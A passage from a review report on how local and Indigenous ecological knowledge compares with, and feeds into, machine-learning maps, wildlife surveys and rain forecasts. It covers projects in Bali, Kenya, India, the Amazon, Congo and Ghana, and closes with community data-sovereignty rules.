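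m = ra + f(1 − a).

Suppose agroforestry covers 5% of a forest, and a model correctly labels 90% of it but also mislabels 5% of the remaining area as agroforestry. The map would show agroforestry on 9.25% of the forest, nearly twice the true area. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of agroforestry and other pixels, the same model would have an F1 score of about 0.92. To estimate the area properly, the mapping team would need to check points chosen at random across the whole forest.

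#### Choosing a map with local partners

The researchers left the choice of the final map to Wisnu and BRASTI, a conservation organisation from the four Tamblingan villages. The version with the best statistics at that point showed rice paddies along the shore of Lake Tamblingan, where grasses growing in shallow water reflect light much as paddies do. The lake is sacred, and a map suggesting commercial farming there would particularly offend the community.

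The researchers therefore added training samples from around the lake, and the areas wrongly mapped as paddies shrank noticeably. The F1 score for agroforestry rose from 0.60 to 0.62, while the average score for rice fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Someone who looked only at the rice score would have kept the old map. In this case, local knowledge both supplied labels and determined which mistakes mattered most.

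Residents and researchers can also correct official maps without any machine learning. When the team visited ten streams shown on Indonesia's official water map, which dates from 2000, two were dry in the middle of the rainy season. Ten streams are too few to estimate the map's error, but the dry ones show that it needs updating.

#### Cost, skills and image prices

Sughiarta and colleagues consider the support vector machine the best compromise between accuracy and ease of use, and say it responded better than the other models to new field data. It runs on a rented cloud computer, but users have to type commands, which many non-engineers find awkward. A random forest runs on an old laptop with free mapping software, but it found very little of the agroforestry. The U-Net can run on a modest computer, but it is the most complicated to build and becomes expensive as the data grow.

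The images are a major constraint. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images, but their pixels are at best 10 metres across, so each covers the same area as about seven of Planet Labs' pixels. The team found the Sentinel-2 images too coarse for small agroforestry plots. Planet Labs charges for its images, but it and Google both supported the project with grants. A foundation that relies on a grant for images of its plots may have to stop updating the map when the grant ends.

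Staff are also scarce, because many talented young people in Bali prefer tourism, which pays better. The researchers have used tutorials and online workshops to teach Wisnu's members to make simple maps themselves. A foundation in this position may find a less accurate method that its own staff can repeat every year more useful than a better map that only a university can update.

### Crop photographs from motorcycle helmets in Kenya

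Catherine Nakalembe of the University of Maryland, who also worked on the comparison of African cropland maps, leads a project that collects labels much faster. Field agents in Kenya rode along country roads with cameras on their helmets. Software then identified the crop in each photograph and, according to slides by Nakalembe and Zvonkov, moved the recorded location from the road into the field.

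Chandran's Rest of World article *Western AI Models “Fail Spectacularly” in Farms and Forests Abroad* (2026) reports that volunteers took over 5 million images in two weeks. *Helmets Labeling Crops* (2025), the University of Maryland team's own account, gives a far smaller figure for Kenya, where the researchers processed 32,804 images from two growing seasons and discarded 28,580 of them as unsuitable. The larger figure may count raw frames or include other countries, as the project has also worked in Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria.

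The dataset has 4,925 labelled points from 16 counties, and its public record, *Helmets Kenya Crop Type Dataset*, credits more than 50 data collectors by name. Maize accounts for 4,351 of the points, or 88%. Sugarcane, banana and wheat make up nearly all the rest, leaving fewer than 30 points for all other crops, including tea, beans, rice and cassava. Collecting locally did not prevent the usual shortage of examples for less common crops. Students and researchers in Maryland did much of the checking by comparing the photographs with satellite images, with help from an official at Kenya's agriculture ministry.

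#### The maize map

To test the labels, the team trained a random forest to map maize in Nakuru County. Its overall accuracy was 71.1%. It found 58.2% of the maize, and 45.7% of what it marked as maize was maize, which gives an F1 score of 0.51. These figures imply that maize covered about 26% of the area tested, so a map showing no maize would have been 74% accurate. The model's map is still more useful than a blank one, but it overstates the maize area by about 27%.

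In a small earlier test, Kerner, Nakalembe and Becker-Reshef (2020) used field labels from western Kenya and reached accuracy of up to 64% for maize and 70% for cassava, which gives some idea of how hard the task is (*Field-Level Crop Type Classification with k Nearest Neighbors*). They warned that their labels came from an atypical growing season, so a model trained on them might not work as well in a normal year. The two studies covered different places and used different measures, so comparing them cannot show whether helmet cameras produce better maps than ordinary surveys.

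#### Roadside labels and the rest of the region

Roadside labels may not represent the land farther away. In a Microsoft study, *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 2,478 of the helmet labels to train a different model, which only separates cropland from other land. They then estimated how well it would perform across a square of Kenya about 110 kilometres on each side.

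Their method gives more influence to labels from the kinds of land that the riders seldom photographed. A second program learns to distinguish labelled points from points chosen at random across the region. If it puts the chance that a point is a labelled one at q, the label gets the weight

w = (1 − q) / q.

A label from a typical roadside field, with q = 0.9, gets a weight of 0.11, and one from rarely photographed land, with q = 0.1, gets a weight of 9. The researchers start with the model's predictions for 20,000 random points, then correct them using the model's weighted mistakes on the labelled points.

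Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for cropland and for other land, was 0.93 with randomly chosen test labels and 0.76 with whole held-out blocks of land five kilometres across. The estimate for the whole region was 0.61.

Much of the problem comes from how the labels were made. Each photograph supplied a crop label for the field and an "other land" label for the camera's position, so every example of other land was a road. A model can learn to tell maize from a road without learning to tell it from woodland, and trees cover 44% of the region.

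The estimate of 0.61 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82, because a few labels carry most of the weight. The researchers measure this with the effective sample size,

n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For example, nine labels with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 9 are equivalent to only 3.6 equally weighted labels. The 2,478 helmet labels were equivalent to 20 equally weighted ones. But the estimate fell below the ordinary score in all 30 repeat runs, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

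Zaytar and colleagues also tested the method in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every parcel. They simulated various ways of collecting labels and compared the scores with the true values. Favouring large parcels inflated the score by up to 0.20. Staying close to roads made almost no difference, so surveyors in Europe could mostly work from the road as long as they included small fields. The weighted method cut the largest average error from 0.18 to 0.07, but it cannot help with land that has no labels at all.

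### Counting trees on small farms in Maharashtra

Farmers for Forests' *The Muddy Reality of Counting Carbon* describes the organisation's promise to pay smallholders in the Indian state of Maharashtra each year according to how many of their newly planted trees survived. A wrong label can therefore cost a farmer money. Staff first tied a printed code to every tree and scanned the codes on each visit, but rain damaged the codes, people swapped some of them for fun, and the work took far too long.

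Satellite images with three-metre pixels did not show the young trees, and sharper images would have quadrupled the cost of monitoring. The organisation turned to drones, whose pictures showed individual trees, and to DeepForest, a tree detector from the University of Florida. The staff had read that DeepForest was 70% to 75% accurate across different types of forest. They adapted its code to their own pictures and later built their own detector.

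A detector's mistakes would change what farmers earn. If it missed three trees in ten, a farmer with 50 living trees would be paid for only 35. False detections would raise payments and could hide the deaths of real trees. A fair test would therefore measure both kinds of error, preferably with separate results for young trees, which are the hardest to see and qualify for payments from their first year.

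*TreeLens Detectron2 Tree Detection Model*, a public page from Farmers for Forests, offers the organisation's tree detector for anyone to use but gives no accuracy figures. The model draws a box around each tree and can estimate its height, crown width and weight. It does not record why a farmer planted the tree or what the family uses it for.

### Large satellite models in the tropics

Several laboratories have trained large models on satellite images from around the world, hoping that users will need few labels of their own. Sughiarta and colleagues tried one of these, a Satlas model, on Sentinel-2 images of the Alas Mertajati. It found roads, lakes and built-up land, but no rice paddies or agroforestry. This shows what a small organisation would get if it used the model as supplied, but it does not test what the model could learn. The model's training had not included those two categories,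 the images were coarser than those used for the local models, and the team did not fine-tune it.

Zaytar and colleagues' classifier for Kenya used AlphaEarth, a newer Google model that summarizes the satellite data for each pixel in 64 numbers. Those numbers contain far more information than a single image, but they did not make up for training labels in which every non-cropland example was a road.

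*Agroforestree*, by Sachdeva, Tadeparti and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of large and small models for mixed farming. Its dataset has 353,644 outlined tree crowns from 20 Indian states. Experts also named the species of 23,156 trees in Rajasthan and Karnataka from Google Street View pictures, for about two cents a tree, compared with $50 to $100 a tree for field surveys.

Two of the tests used only satellite images. In the first, models had to find trees in images with half-metre pixels. Even with a very large set of Indian labels, Mask R-CNN, an older and more specialised detector, found only 70% of the trees, and 55% of its detections were right. A detector built on DINOv3, a large general vision model, found 68%, but only 37% of its detections were right.

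The second test was to identify a tree's species from satellite data, measured by average precision over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. AlphaEarth scored 0.17 and an ordinary statistical model trained on free Sentinel images scored 0.22, both too low for a farmer to rely on.

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that large models do not significantly outperform simpler ones on any of their tasks. However, on their street pictures, BioCLIP, a large model for recognising species, scored 0.34 after fine-tuning, while ResNet-50, an older network, scored 0.23. On the rarer species, the scores were 0.30 and 0.19. Large models may therefore be more useful for recognising trees from the ground than from space, at least once somebody has labelled enough local examples.

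These labels have the same weakness as the Kenyan ones, because Street View shows only trees near roads. The team tied each label to a single crown because an error of a few metres, which would usually leave a label inside a maize field, could put it on the wrong species in a mixed plot. Mapping Balinese agroforestry plant by plant would require similar precision and would still miss the coffee growing under the clove trees.

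### Whether local labels made the difference

The Bali project gives the best reason to think that local labels can correct a model for one place, because its map, made with such labels, was the first to show agroforestry there. But to measure the gain, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the local labels and test both versions on the same randomly chosen plots.

The accounts of the projects in Bali, Kenya and Maharashtra include no such comparison. The Satlas model in Bali differed from the local models in its images and categories as well as its labels. For Maharashtra, neither the account of the DeepForest trial nor the page for the organisation's own detector gives an accuracy figure for local farms. The Kenyan team reports a result for its maize map but not for the same map made without the helmet labels. Most of the figures come from the people who built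 the models. The main outside check, by Microsoft, produced a much lower estimate than the usual test on the same labels, although it was for a different model.

A larger Indonesian project, LEAF, could supply the missing comparison. *Charting sustainable food and land-use systems in Indonesia with LEAF* (Rana-Iozzi, 2026) describes how researchers from the University of Sussex and Indonesian universities are combining machine learning with maps drawn by communities in Gorontalo, East Kalimantan and West Papua. The researchers want to find land uses that official sources misclassify or leave out, and are working with local land-management traditions such as *Ilengi*, *Lembo* and *Sasi*. LEAF's published account covers aims and methods but not accuracy. If the researchers also made maps without the communities' contributions and had outsiders check both sets in the field, they could measure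 how much those contributions add in three very different places.

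## Local knowledge compared with field measurements and used as model input

In the mapping projects, local people mostly helped researchers label what a satellite or camera had already recorded. They may also know things that no instrument has recorded. To test this, some researchers have asked residents which animals live in a forest and compared the answers with a survey of the same forest. Others have used local knowledge as input to forecasting models and measured how often the forecasts were right.

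### Interviews and forest walks in the Amazon

Researchers often survey rainforest animals by cutting a trail, called a line transect, and counting the animals they see while walking along it. Braga-Pereira, Morcatty and colleagues (2022), in *Congruence of local ecological knowledge (LEK)-based methods and line-transect surveys*, compared such counts with interviews at 18 sites in Brazil and Peru. Between 2011 and 2017, pairs of observers walked 9,221 kilometres in daylight. The researchers also showed 291 people from 17 villages pictures of the species expected nearby and asked them to rate each species from 0 (absent) to 3 (abundant). The comparison covered 91 species, mostly mammals.

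Overall, people gave higher ratings to species that the walkers saw more often. When the researchers merged closely related species into 54 groups, counts and ratings rose together in 30 groups and moved in opposite directions in two. The researchers used a lenient threshold, accepting any correlation above 0.113. That threshold suits about 300 independent observations, but everyone in a village was rating the same forest, and the walkers supplied only one count per species and site. With 18 independent sites, the threshold would be about 0.47. Averaging the ratings within each village would remove some noise and probably raise the correlations, so many of the 30 groups might still pass the higher threshold.

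The two methods disagreed most about animals that are hard to see. In about 40% of cases, the walkers never saw a species that earlier studies had placed in the area. They saw no porcupines, though everyone interviewed about porcupines reported them. There was no significant agreement on nocturnal animals, as expected, since the walks ended at three in the afternoon. There was also no significant agreement on species that people hunt heavily or not at all. Heavily hunted animals may hide from walkers, while hunters also notice tracks, droppings and calls. Fragoso, Levi and colleagues (2016) had already criticized such surveys on similar grounds in *Line Transect Surveys Underdetect Terrestrial Mammals*.

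The walkers saw more animals in seasonally flooded forest than on higher ground, as the researchers had expected, but the interviewees' ratings showed no difference. People probably judge "abundant" by what is normal where they live. Ratings are therefore better for following changes in one village than for comparing villages. A training dataset that pooled ratings from several villages would give the same label to quite different numbers of animals. Braga-Pereira and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate actual numbers, for example by laying out seeds.

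They put the cost of the walks at about $161,368 and that of the interviews at $1,700. The interview figure covers only one day's pay for two interviewers in each village. It leaves out travel and food, which the figure for the walks includes, and the time the researchers had already spent earning people's trust. Even at ten times the estimate, the interviews would cost only about a tenth as much as the walks.

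#### Agreement among neighbours

Where nobody has surveyed the animals, researchers can check people's reports against each other, a method called consensus analysis. Its simplest form assumes that each person knows the answer to a question with probability d and otherwise guesses. Agreement between two people, corrected for chance, is then about d², so a corrected agreement of 36% gives a d of 0.6.

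Braga-Pereira, Mayor and colleagues (2024) used this method to validate reports from the Amazon in *Predicting animal abundance through local ecological knowledge*. According to the British Ecological Society, people agreed well about howler monkeys, which are active by day and often hunted, but poorly about the elusive Neotropical otter.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but neighbours talk to each other, so a rumour about a jaguar can make their reports agree even if they are wrong. The method can also give too little weight to the one fisher who knows where the otters are, much as majority voting discards a correct label that only one person gives.

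### Hunters and cameras in the Congo

van Vliet, Rovero and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of local ecological knowledge versus camera trapping*, worked in the heavily hunted forests around Yangambi in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They asked 234 hunters from 14 villages when and where they had last come across each species. The hunters gave the place on a map divided into squares 4.2 kilometres across. Later that year the team set up 71 automatic cameras, of which 59 produced usable pictures, for nearly 50 days each.

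The hunters reported 22 kinds of ground-living mammal and the cameras photographed 16, for a combined total of 24. For the 14 kinds that the team could compare, the number of hunters who had recently come across an animal had a rank correlation of 0.62 with how often the cameras photographed it. Its correlation with the estimated share of sites the animal occupied was weaker, at 0.48, and could have arisen by chance.

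Hunters also reported most species over a wider area than the cameras did. They reported bushpigs in 37 squares, while only nine cameras photographed one. Chimpanzees were an exception, as the three cameras that photographed them were all in places where no hunter had reported any, although hunters had reported them in 16 other squares. This may be because each hunter was asked only for the place of the last encounter.

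In later years, cameras photographed four of the species that only the hunters had reported in 2018, but they never photographed an okapi, a leopard or a forest buffalo. Van Vliet and colleagues argue that hunters are good at recognising species and that these three are hard to confuse with anything else, so they conclude that the cameras missed them. The researchers had also seen hunters take two forest buffalo, which is strong evidence for the buffalo but little evidence for the okapi or the leopard.

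A rough calculation shows how little one survey without a picture proves. The cameras ran for 2,806 days in total, and the least photographed species appeared about twice. If another species appeared a third as often on average, the chance of getting no picture of it would be

e^(−0.65) ≈ 52%.

After four such surveys, the chance would fall to about 7%, so the missing pictures from later years are stronger evidence. But a list based on hundreds of people can easily include a species by mistake. If each of 234 hunters had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a leopard, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 90% (1 − 0.99²³⁴). The number of hunters who report a rare animal is therefore much better evidence than whether anyone reported it.

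*Quantifying spatial patterns of game vertebrate abundance in Amazonian forests* (Sampaio, Morato and colleagues, 2025) compares interviews with 187 hunters against pictures from 631 camera placements around 70 communities in Brazil, looking at how far from each community 17 species occurred. The two methods agreed especially well on large animals that suffer from hunting, such as tapirs and white-lipped peccaries. Hunters have the most reason to watch these animals, so the result may not extend to other species, such as small frogs.

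### What a disagreement can mean

When hunters report an animal that a camera in the same place has not photographed, the hunters could be mistaken or the camera could have missed it. Both records could also be accurate if the animal passed through before the camera was there. In the Amazon study, the interviews and walks at a site were up to two years apart.

The chance that the animal is there depends on how often each source makes mistakes. Suppose a species lives in a share ψ of the squares on a map. Where it is present, a camera photographs it with probability p and hunters report it with probability r. Where it is absent, hunters still report it with probability f. If the hunters have reported it and the camera has not photographed it, the chance that it is present is

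P = ψr(1 − p) / [ψr(1 − p) + (1 − ψ)f].

If ψ is 15%, p is 30% and r is 80%, the probability that the animal is there is 66% when f is 5% and 33% when f is 20%. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so determining whether the animal is probably there requires a separate estimate of how often hunters make false reports.

Researchers in South Africa's Garden Route combined local knowledge and camera-trap photographs in one model, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Combining local ecological knowledge with camera traps* (2024). When the pandemic prevented personal interviews, they sent an online questionnaire through mailing lists, Facebook and WhatsApp and received 247 responses. The questionnaire and the cameras used the same map grid, so the researchers could treat both residents' reports and photographs as imperfect evidence of whether a species lives in a given square, with a separate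 error rate for the residents' reports.

### Farmers' signs in rain forecasts

Farmers in northern Ghana forecast rain from signs such as the behaviour of animals and plants. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Nyadzi (2020) found that the farmers and the national weather agency each correctly forecast roughly one in three daily rainfall events. The farmers' skill improved with age and experience. To measure it, researchers trained farmers to send in their forecasts by phone app and to record rainfall, as *Techniques and skills of indigenous weather and seasonal climate forecast* describes.

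Paparrizos, Vignola and Sutanto (2024), in *Integrating user- and data-driven weather forecasts*, combined forecasts from 142 farmers in Guatemala, Bangladesh and Ghana with those from a weather model. Each morning the farmers entered a forecast for the day, and the combined forecast was "rain" if either the farmers or the model expected rain. This reduced everything a farmer had noticed to a yes or a no, much as wildlife officials in the Yukon reduced hunters' experience to numbers and lines on maps.

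A later project replaced the fixed rule with machine learning. According to Wageningen University & Research's *ML-CLIMATE*, the models took the local signs and the scientific forecast as inputs and learned from observed rainfall how to combine them. Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts That Integrate Indigenous Knowledge*, tested this approach against measurements from four rain gauges in northern Ghana.

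Both teams used the Hanssen-Kuipers score,

HK = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct dry forecasts).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that says "rain" every day scores 0.

| Place and method of combining | Scientific forecast | Farmers' forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, either says rain | 0.24 | 0.21 | – |
| Bangladesh, either says rain | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
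| Ghana, either says rain | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Northern Ghana, machine learning | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Paparrizos and colleagues write that combining the forecasts can improve accuracy, but the simple rule helped only slightly in Bangladesh and did worse than the scientific forecast in Ghana. This is because it adds up false alarms as well as hits. Suppose the scientific forecast catches 80% of rainy days and gives a false alarm on 21% of dry ones, while the farmers catch 70% and give a false alarm on 24%. These figures are invented to match the two Ghanaian scores, 0.59 and 0.46. If the errors are independent, the combined forecast catches 94% of rainy days but gives a false alarm on 40% of dry ones, for a score of 0.54. In Guatemala the rule apparently forecast rain every day, and the team could not calculate a score.

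The measurements in Bangladesh may also have made the farmers' forecasts look less accurate than they were. The official gauges were more than 10 kilometres from their villages, so a farmer who correctly forecast a local shower could be marked wrong because the gauge stayed dry.

The machine-learning result is much better, and *Next-generation hybrid precipitation forecasts that integrate Indigenous knowledge* also reports gains in accuracy over both separate forecasts. But these comparisons are with the raw forecasts, and machine learning can improve a scientific forecast without farmers' knowledge. For example, if the weather model often predicts light rain on days that turn out dry, a program trained on local rainfall can learn to ignore those predictions. As with the local map labels, measuring what the farmers' signs add would require training the same program without them.

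The signs farmers use to forecast rain are becoming less reliable as the climate changes. Enoch Bessah of the DIPPER Lab, which works on an app for indigenous weather forecasting in Ghana, says that signs farmers relied on in the past are no longer consistent. This is a distribution shift for a model trained on old observations, because a bird that used to arrive just before the rains may now arrive weeks too early. Developers could retrain the model every season to handle this, if farmers keep reporting both the signs and the rainfall.

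### Drought warnings in Kenya

*ITIKI* (Masinde, 2012) combined local knowledge with weather data to warn of droughts in the Mbeere and Bunyore regions of Kenya, using mobile phones and cheap weather sensors. It stored the indigenous knowledge with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Suppose the rule is that good rains are likely if the ants are busy and the trees are flowering heavily. An observer might rate the first condition 0.8 true and the second 0.6. A common way of combining them is to take the lower value, so the rule would apply with a strength of 0.6. This keeps more of the observer's judgment than a yes or a no, although somebody still has to choose the numbers.

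*Downscaling Africa's Drought Forecasts through Integration of Indigenous and Scientific Drought Forecasts*, a later paper by Masinde, Mwagha and Tadesse, uses fuzzy cognitive maps. In these diagrams, arrows connect causes to effects, and a number on each arrow shows how strongly the cause raises or lowers the effect. The maps can represent an elder's account of how wind, flowering and rain are related, including loops that a list of rules would leave out.

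Masinde reports accuracies of 70% to 98% for forecasts from one day to four years ahead. These figures are for the system's neural networks, which are separate from the fuzzy logic that held the indigenous knowledge, so they do not show whether that knowledge improved the forecasts. Besides accuracy, *An innovative drought early warning system for sub-Saharan Africa* gives relevance, acceptability and resilience as reasons for including indigenous knowledge. A warning that farmers believe may do more good than a slightly more accurate one that they ignore, but testing this would require tracking what farmers do after a warning.

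In Africa Live's *Central University of Technology’s ITIKI Project*, Masinde also recalls that farmers used to expect rain every March 28th and says they can no longer rely on it.

### Local people deciding what to measure

In Kakadu National Park in northern Australia, local knowledge determined what the models were trained to detect. The park's Bininj traditional owners worked with scientists and Microsoft on drone images of the wetlands, and decided which places to watch and which signs would show that the country was healthy. Two of these signs were the return of magpie geese and the retreat of para grass, an introduced plant that crowds out native ones. The team then trained models to find the geese and the grass in the images.

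A better test of these models than whether local knowledge made them more accurate would be whether the results help the traditional owners decide where to clear the grass. The owners in Kakadu chose what the models would detect before training began, so it makes little sense to compare their accuracy with that of a model that counted crocodiles. The Balinese partners who rejected a map showing rice paddies on a sacred lake had a similar influence, but only after the researchers had drawn up the categories and trained the model.

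Local knowledge can also be compared with sound recordings, because people who live in a forest may judge its condition partly by what they hear. One research project set out to work with forest communities to place sound recorders, then compare the signs of a healthy forest that residents recognise with those that a machine-learning model finds in the recordings. If the two lists differed, the researchers would learn what the model overlooks, and perhaps what residents have stopped noticing. Residents would need to list their signs before seeing the model's results, because the results might influence what they listen for.

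### Two-eyed seeing

Most of these comparisons test local knowledge against a scientific measurement. Critics object that this makes the scientific measurement the standard. If a hunter's account matches a camera's record, the match is treated as evidence that the hunter is accurate, but not that the camera is.

One reply is "two-eyed seeing", or *Etuaptmumk* in the language of the Mi'kmaq of eastern Canada, which means seeing the strengths of Indigenous knowledge with one eye and those of western science with the other, and using both together. *From data to decisions* (Gonzalez, August and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a proposal for global standards for monitoring biodiversity. The standards would accept stories and knowledge of particular places alongside numbers, and would let communities set the purpose of the monitoring, such as upholding the dignity of nature as a relative. Māori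 communities, for example, have their own indicator species and their own ways of judging whether a place is healthy.

The proposal also calls for accredited methods and indicators that countries can compare. A Māori elder's account of a river would probably affect a national report only if it changed the value of an indicator, and whoever accredits the methods would decide how it could do that. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, argues in a discussion of early warning systems that holders of local knowledge should be designers and decision-makers as well as informants. Giving them seats on the accrediting body would be one way to do that.

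The objection is weaker for rainfall than for most other subjects. Farmers in Ghana measured the rain themselves in simple buckets, and they care about rainfall at least as much as meteorologists do, so they have their own reasons to want to know if a bird's call no longer comes before rain. The objection is much stronger for knowledge that involves no prediction, such as what a community owes to a sacred lake, because no instrument could confirm or refute it.

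Animal surveys fall somewhere in between. Braga-Pereira and colleagues recommend that scientists use interviews to check whether their survey walks have missed a species, which partly reverses the roles. At least one of the two observers on each walk in their study was a local monitor, so the walks also relied on local skill.

Two-eyed seeing offers no guidance for cases where the two kinds of knowledge conflict. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues describe a "multiple evidence-based approach", in which researchers and knowledge holders meet repeatedly to work through where their accounts agree and diverge. In Yangambi, the hunters who reported okapi could show the researchers where they saw them, and the two groups could place the next cameras there together. If the cameras still recorded no okapi after several years, the researchers and hunters might continue to disagree, but anyone setting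 a hunting limit for the area would have to decide whether to count the okapi as present.

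## What contributors report and the rules communities set for their data

People who supply knowledge to a dataset seldom publish accounts of the experience, so most of what is known about it comes from the researchers who recruited them. In one of the most detailed accounts, *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain how they built World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes from 106 countries that volunteers described in spring 2024. Cooking is only partly ecological knowledge, but it depends on what grows nearby and people learn much of it from relatives, so the project ran into many of the same problems that a plant-use dataset would.

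### Collecting dishes through friends and relatives

The organisers, most of them machine-learning researchers, wanted data on dishes missing from datasets drawn from the web. They recruited "community ambassadors", people with close ties to a region, who passed an online form to people they knew. General posts on social media brought in few entries, and the ambassador for Egypt eventually wrote to people one by one. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups, and the organisers agreed, although this mixed the project with their private messages.

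Recruiting this way made coverage depend on personal contacts. Africa has 512 of the dishes, South America 11 and Oceania 3. On the project's leaderboard, four people account for all 85 Algerian dishes and one person for all 33 from the Philippines. The Nigerian ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, had supplied few dishes, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to tell others about the project. An outsider who saw Nigeria at the top of the leaderboard with 103 dishes would probably have thought the country was well covered.

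The project had no money to pay contributors. Some ambassadors therefore approached fewer people, because they would be asking friends and family to work for nothing. The ambassadors themselves translated, held office hours and checked entries, and one filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online. Contributors rang their mothers and grandmothers to ask about ingredients and utensils. The finished dataset shows none of this work, only a row for each dish. (The Bali plant project at least paid its collectors.)

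Several parts of the form did not fit the people who used it.

| Part of the form | What went wrong | What the organisers did |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People could read it in translation but did not understand terms such as "cookies" | Wrote a short version with a link to the full one |
| Country | Many dishes belong to several countries, or to one group within a country | Allowed several countries and added boxes for region and cultural group |
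| Dish | The same dish contains cassava in one region and maize meal in another | Recorded the ingredients separately |
| Picture | Contributors uploaded pictures from the internet without a suitable licence | Held teaching sessions and deleted pictures of unclear origin |
| Language | The form asked for English | Accepted some entries in French and translated them |

The dataset gives names in 131 languages, but the descriptions are almost all in English. Only 372 of the dishes have a picture, and contributors uploaded only 71 of those. The organisers wanted to publish the dataset under an open licence so that everyone could use it, which required them to prove they had the right to use every picture. They deleted contributors' pictures when they couldn't prove this, and Hall and colleagues regret that the deletions made the collection smaller and less representative.

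The contributors' gains were modest. The organisers thanked them by name, if they agreed, and later added two especially committed ambassadors to the organising team. Some contributors learned about dishes they had grown up eating but could not cook. Ambassadors report that many contributors wanted AI to work better for Africans, but that depends on companies using the dataset to improve their models, which they have no obligation to do. Some ambassadors worried that they were exploiting people's goodwill.

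The volunteers added knowledge that was hard to find elsewhere. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) reports that 462 of their 765 dishes had no match in World Cuisines, a larger dataset taken from Wikipedia and its sister sites. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries. In Nigeria, pottage is a whole category, and the volunteers entered three kinds: *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*. The figure of 462 may be somewhat too high, because a dish spelled differently in the two datasets would count as missing.

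### How much nine accounts can establish

Hall and colleagues base their findings largely on the recollections of nine organisers, written or recorded about four to six months after the collection ended. All nine had also been ambassadors. The findings include contributors' opinions only as the organisers remember them, and leave out people who saw the form and ignored it.

Small samples are better at discovering problems than at measuring them. If a problem affects a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people has met it is

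1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects one person in five, the chance that a group includes at least one affected person is 87% with nine people and 49% with three. Once someone points out that a consent form is incomprehensible, the organisers can rewrite it without knowing how many people were confused.

However, the formula assumes a random sample. These nine people had all chosen to take part, had given months to the project, and had reasons to think well of it. Interviewing a hundred more participants would still reveal little about why other people refused.

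### Farmers and Māori on data about their land

Interviews with farmers or Indigenous people about AI and ecological data seem to be rare. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* includes a 2023 study by Doğan and Wood, who interviewed three Indigenous environmental practitioners in the United States about data and digital mapping. They concluded that communities strongly support collective or material benefits for sharing data, and that managing environmental data matters as much as managing health data. Three interviews are too few to estimate what most communities want, but they are a reason to ask more people.

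A case study in *Participatory AI* (2025) describes farmers who gave up control of their field data in return for better weather forecasts. A startup puts weather stations in their fields, owns both the stations and the data, and sells the farmers local forecasts made with machine learning. Farmers normally guard field data because it can affect prices and help competitors. The study generally argues for data ownership by the people concerned, which makes its account of farmers accepting the opposite more credible. But larger farms gain most from the service, and a farmer with no other source of good local forecasts has little room to bargain.

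Consent is harder to arrange when a project collects data from many people at once. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people who run participatory AI projects. One developer of tools for farmers found that the farmers feared disruption, so the developer brought in agricultural advisers as mediators. Such advisers know the farmers and can explain the project in familiar terms, but part of their job is to promote new methods, so a farmer might want a second opinion. Another developer said that many AI projects do not require consent "because it's this new space".

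Māori technologist Amber Craig rejects the kind of bargain the farmers made. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on Craig's workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit that November. Craig compares the collection of Māori data with the surveying and taking of Māori land. Craig says that if Māori keep giving data to large technology companies, the companies will "sell it back to our own people" and promise to tell them about their own knowledge and ancestry. Craig regards information as a living treasure that people should look after, not own.

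Craig also proposes recovering data that others have collected about the land and water of the people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, and storing it on their own land. People there are considering how to do this. Local storage would give them control over who gets new copies, but they would still have to persuade companies and universities to return or delete the copies they already have.

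### Principles and labels

These demands rest on a claim to data sovereignty, a people's right to decide how others collect, use and share data about them. The Inuit partners of Azin and colleagues extend this right to their language, their knowledge and how researchers portray them.

The CARE principles are the best-known attempt to put this into practice. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019, and the letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset of sacred plants could meet every FAIR principle and still contain information that the community never wanted to share.

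CARE does not specify who must sign what, so its effect depends on which documents people write it into. *Climate Transformation and Stewardship* describes a land-restoration project with Tribal partners in which researchers wrote the principles into the project proposal, grant agreement and collaboration agreements from the start. If something goes wrong, a partner can point to a signed commitment. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) reports that New Zealand's research institutions have long collected data about Māori, but that university policies upholding Māori rights to those data are scarce. It proposes starting with findability, governance and community engagement. Findability matters because a community cannot control data it does not know a university holds.

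Software can also give communities some control. *Sustainable Intelligence for the Wild* (2026) presents a design for a wildlife monitoring system. The project team includes a biologist from the Haida Fisheries Program, which works on an archipelago off Canada's Pacific coast. Local partners would keep the raw data, and field equipment would filter out images of human activity and transmit only ecological data. Partners could also inspect the evidence behind the system's answers and reject or freeze updates to what it has learned. Few other projects give local partners a say after training has begun.

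Communities use Traditional Knowledge Labels to show how they want people to treat a particular item. The organisation Local Contexts provides a set of labels, and communities adapt the wording and attach the labels to recordings, photographs or catalogue entries. A community might use a label to identify itself as the source of an item, ask for non-commercial use only, or explain that people traditionally tell a story only at a certain time of year. The labels help museums and researchers who want to treat an item properly but do not know how.

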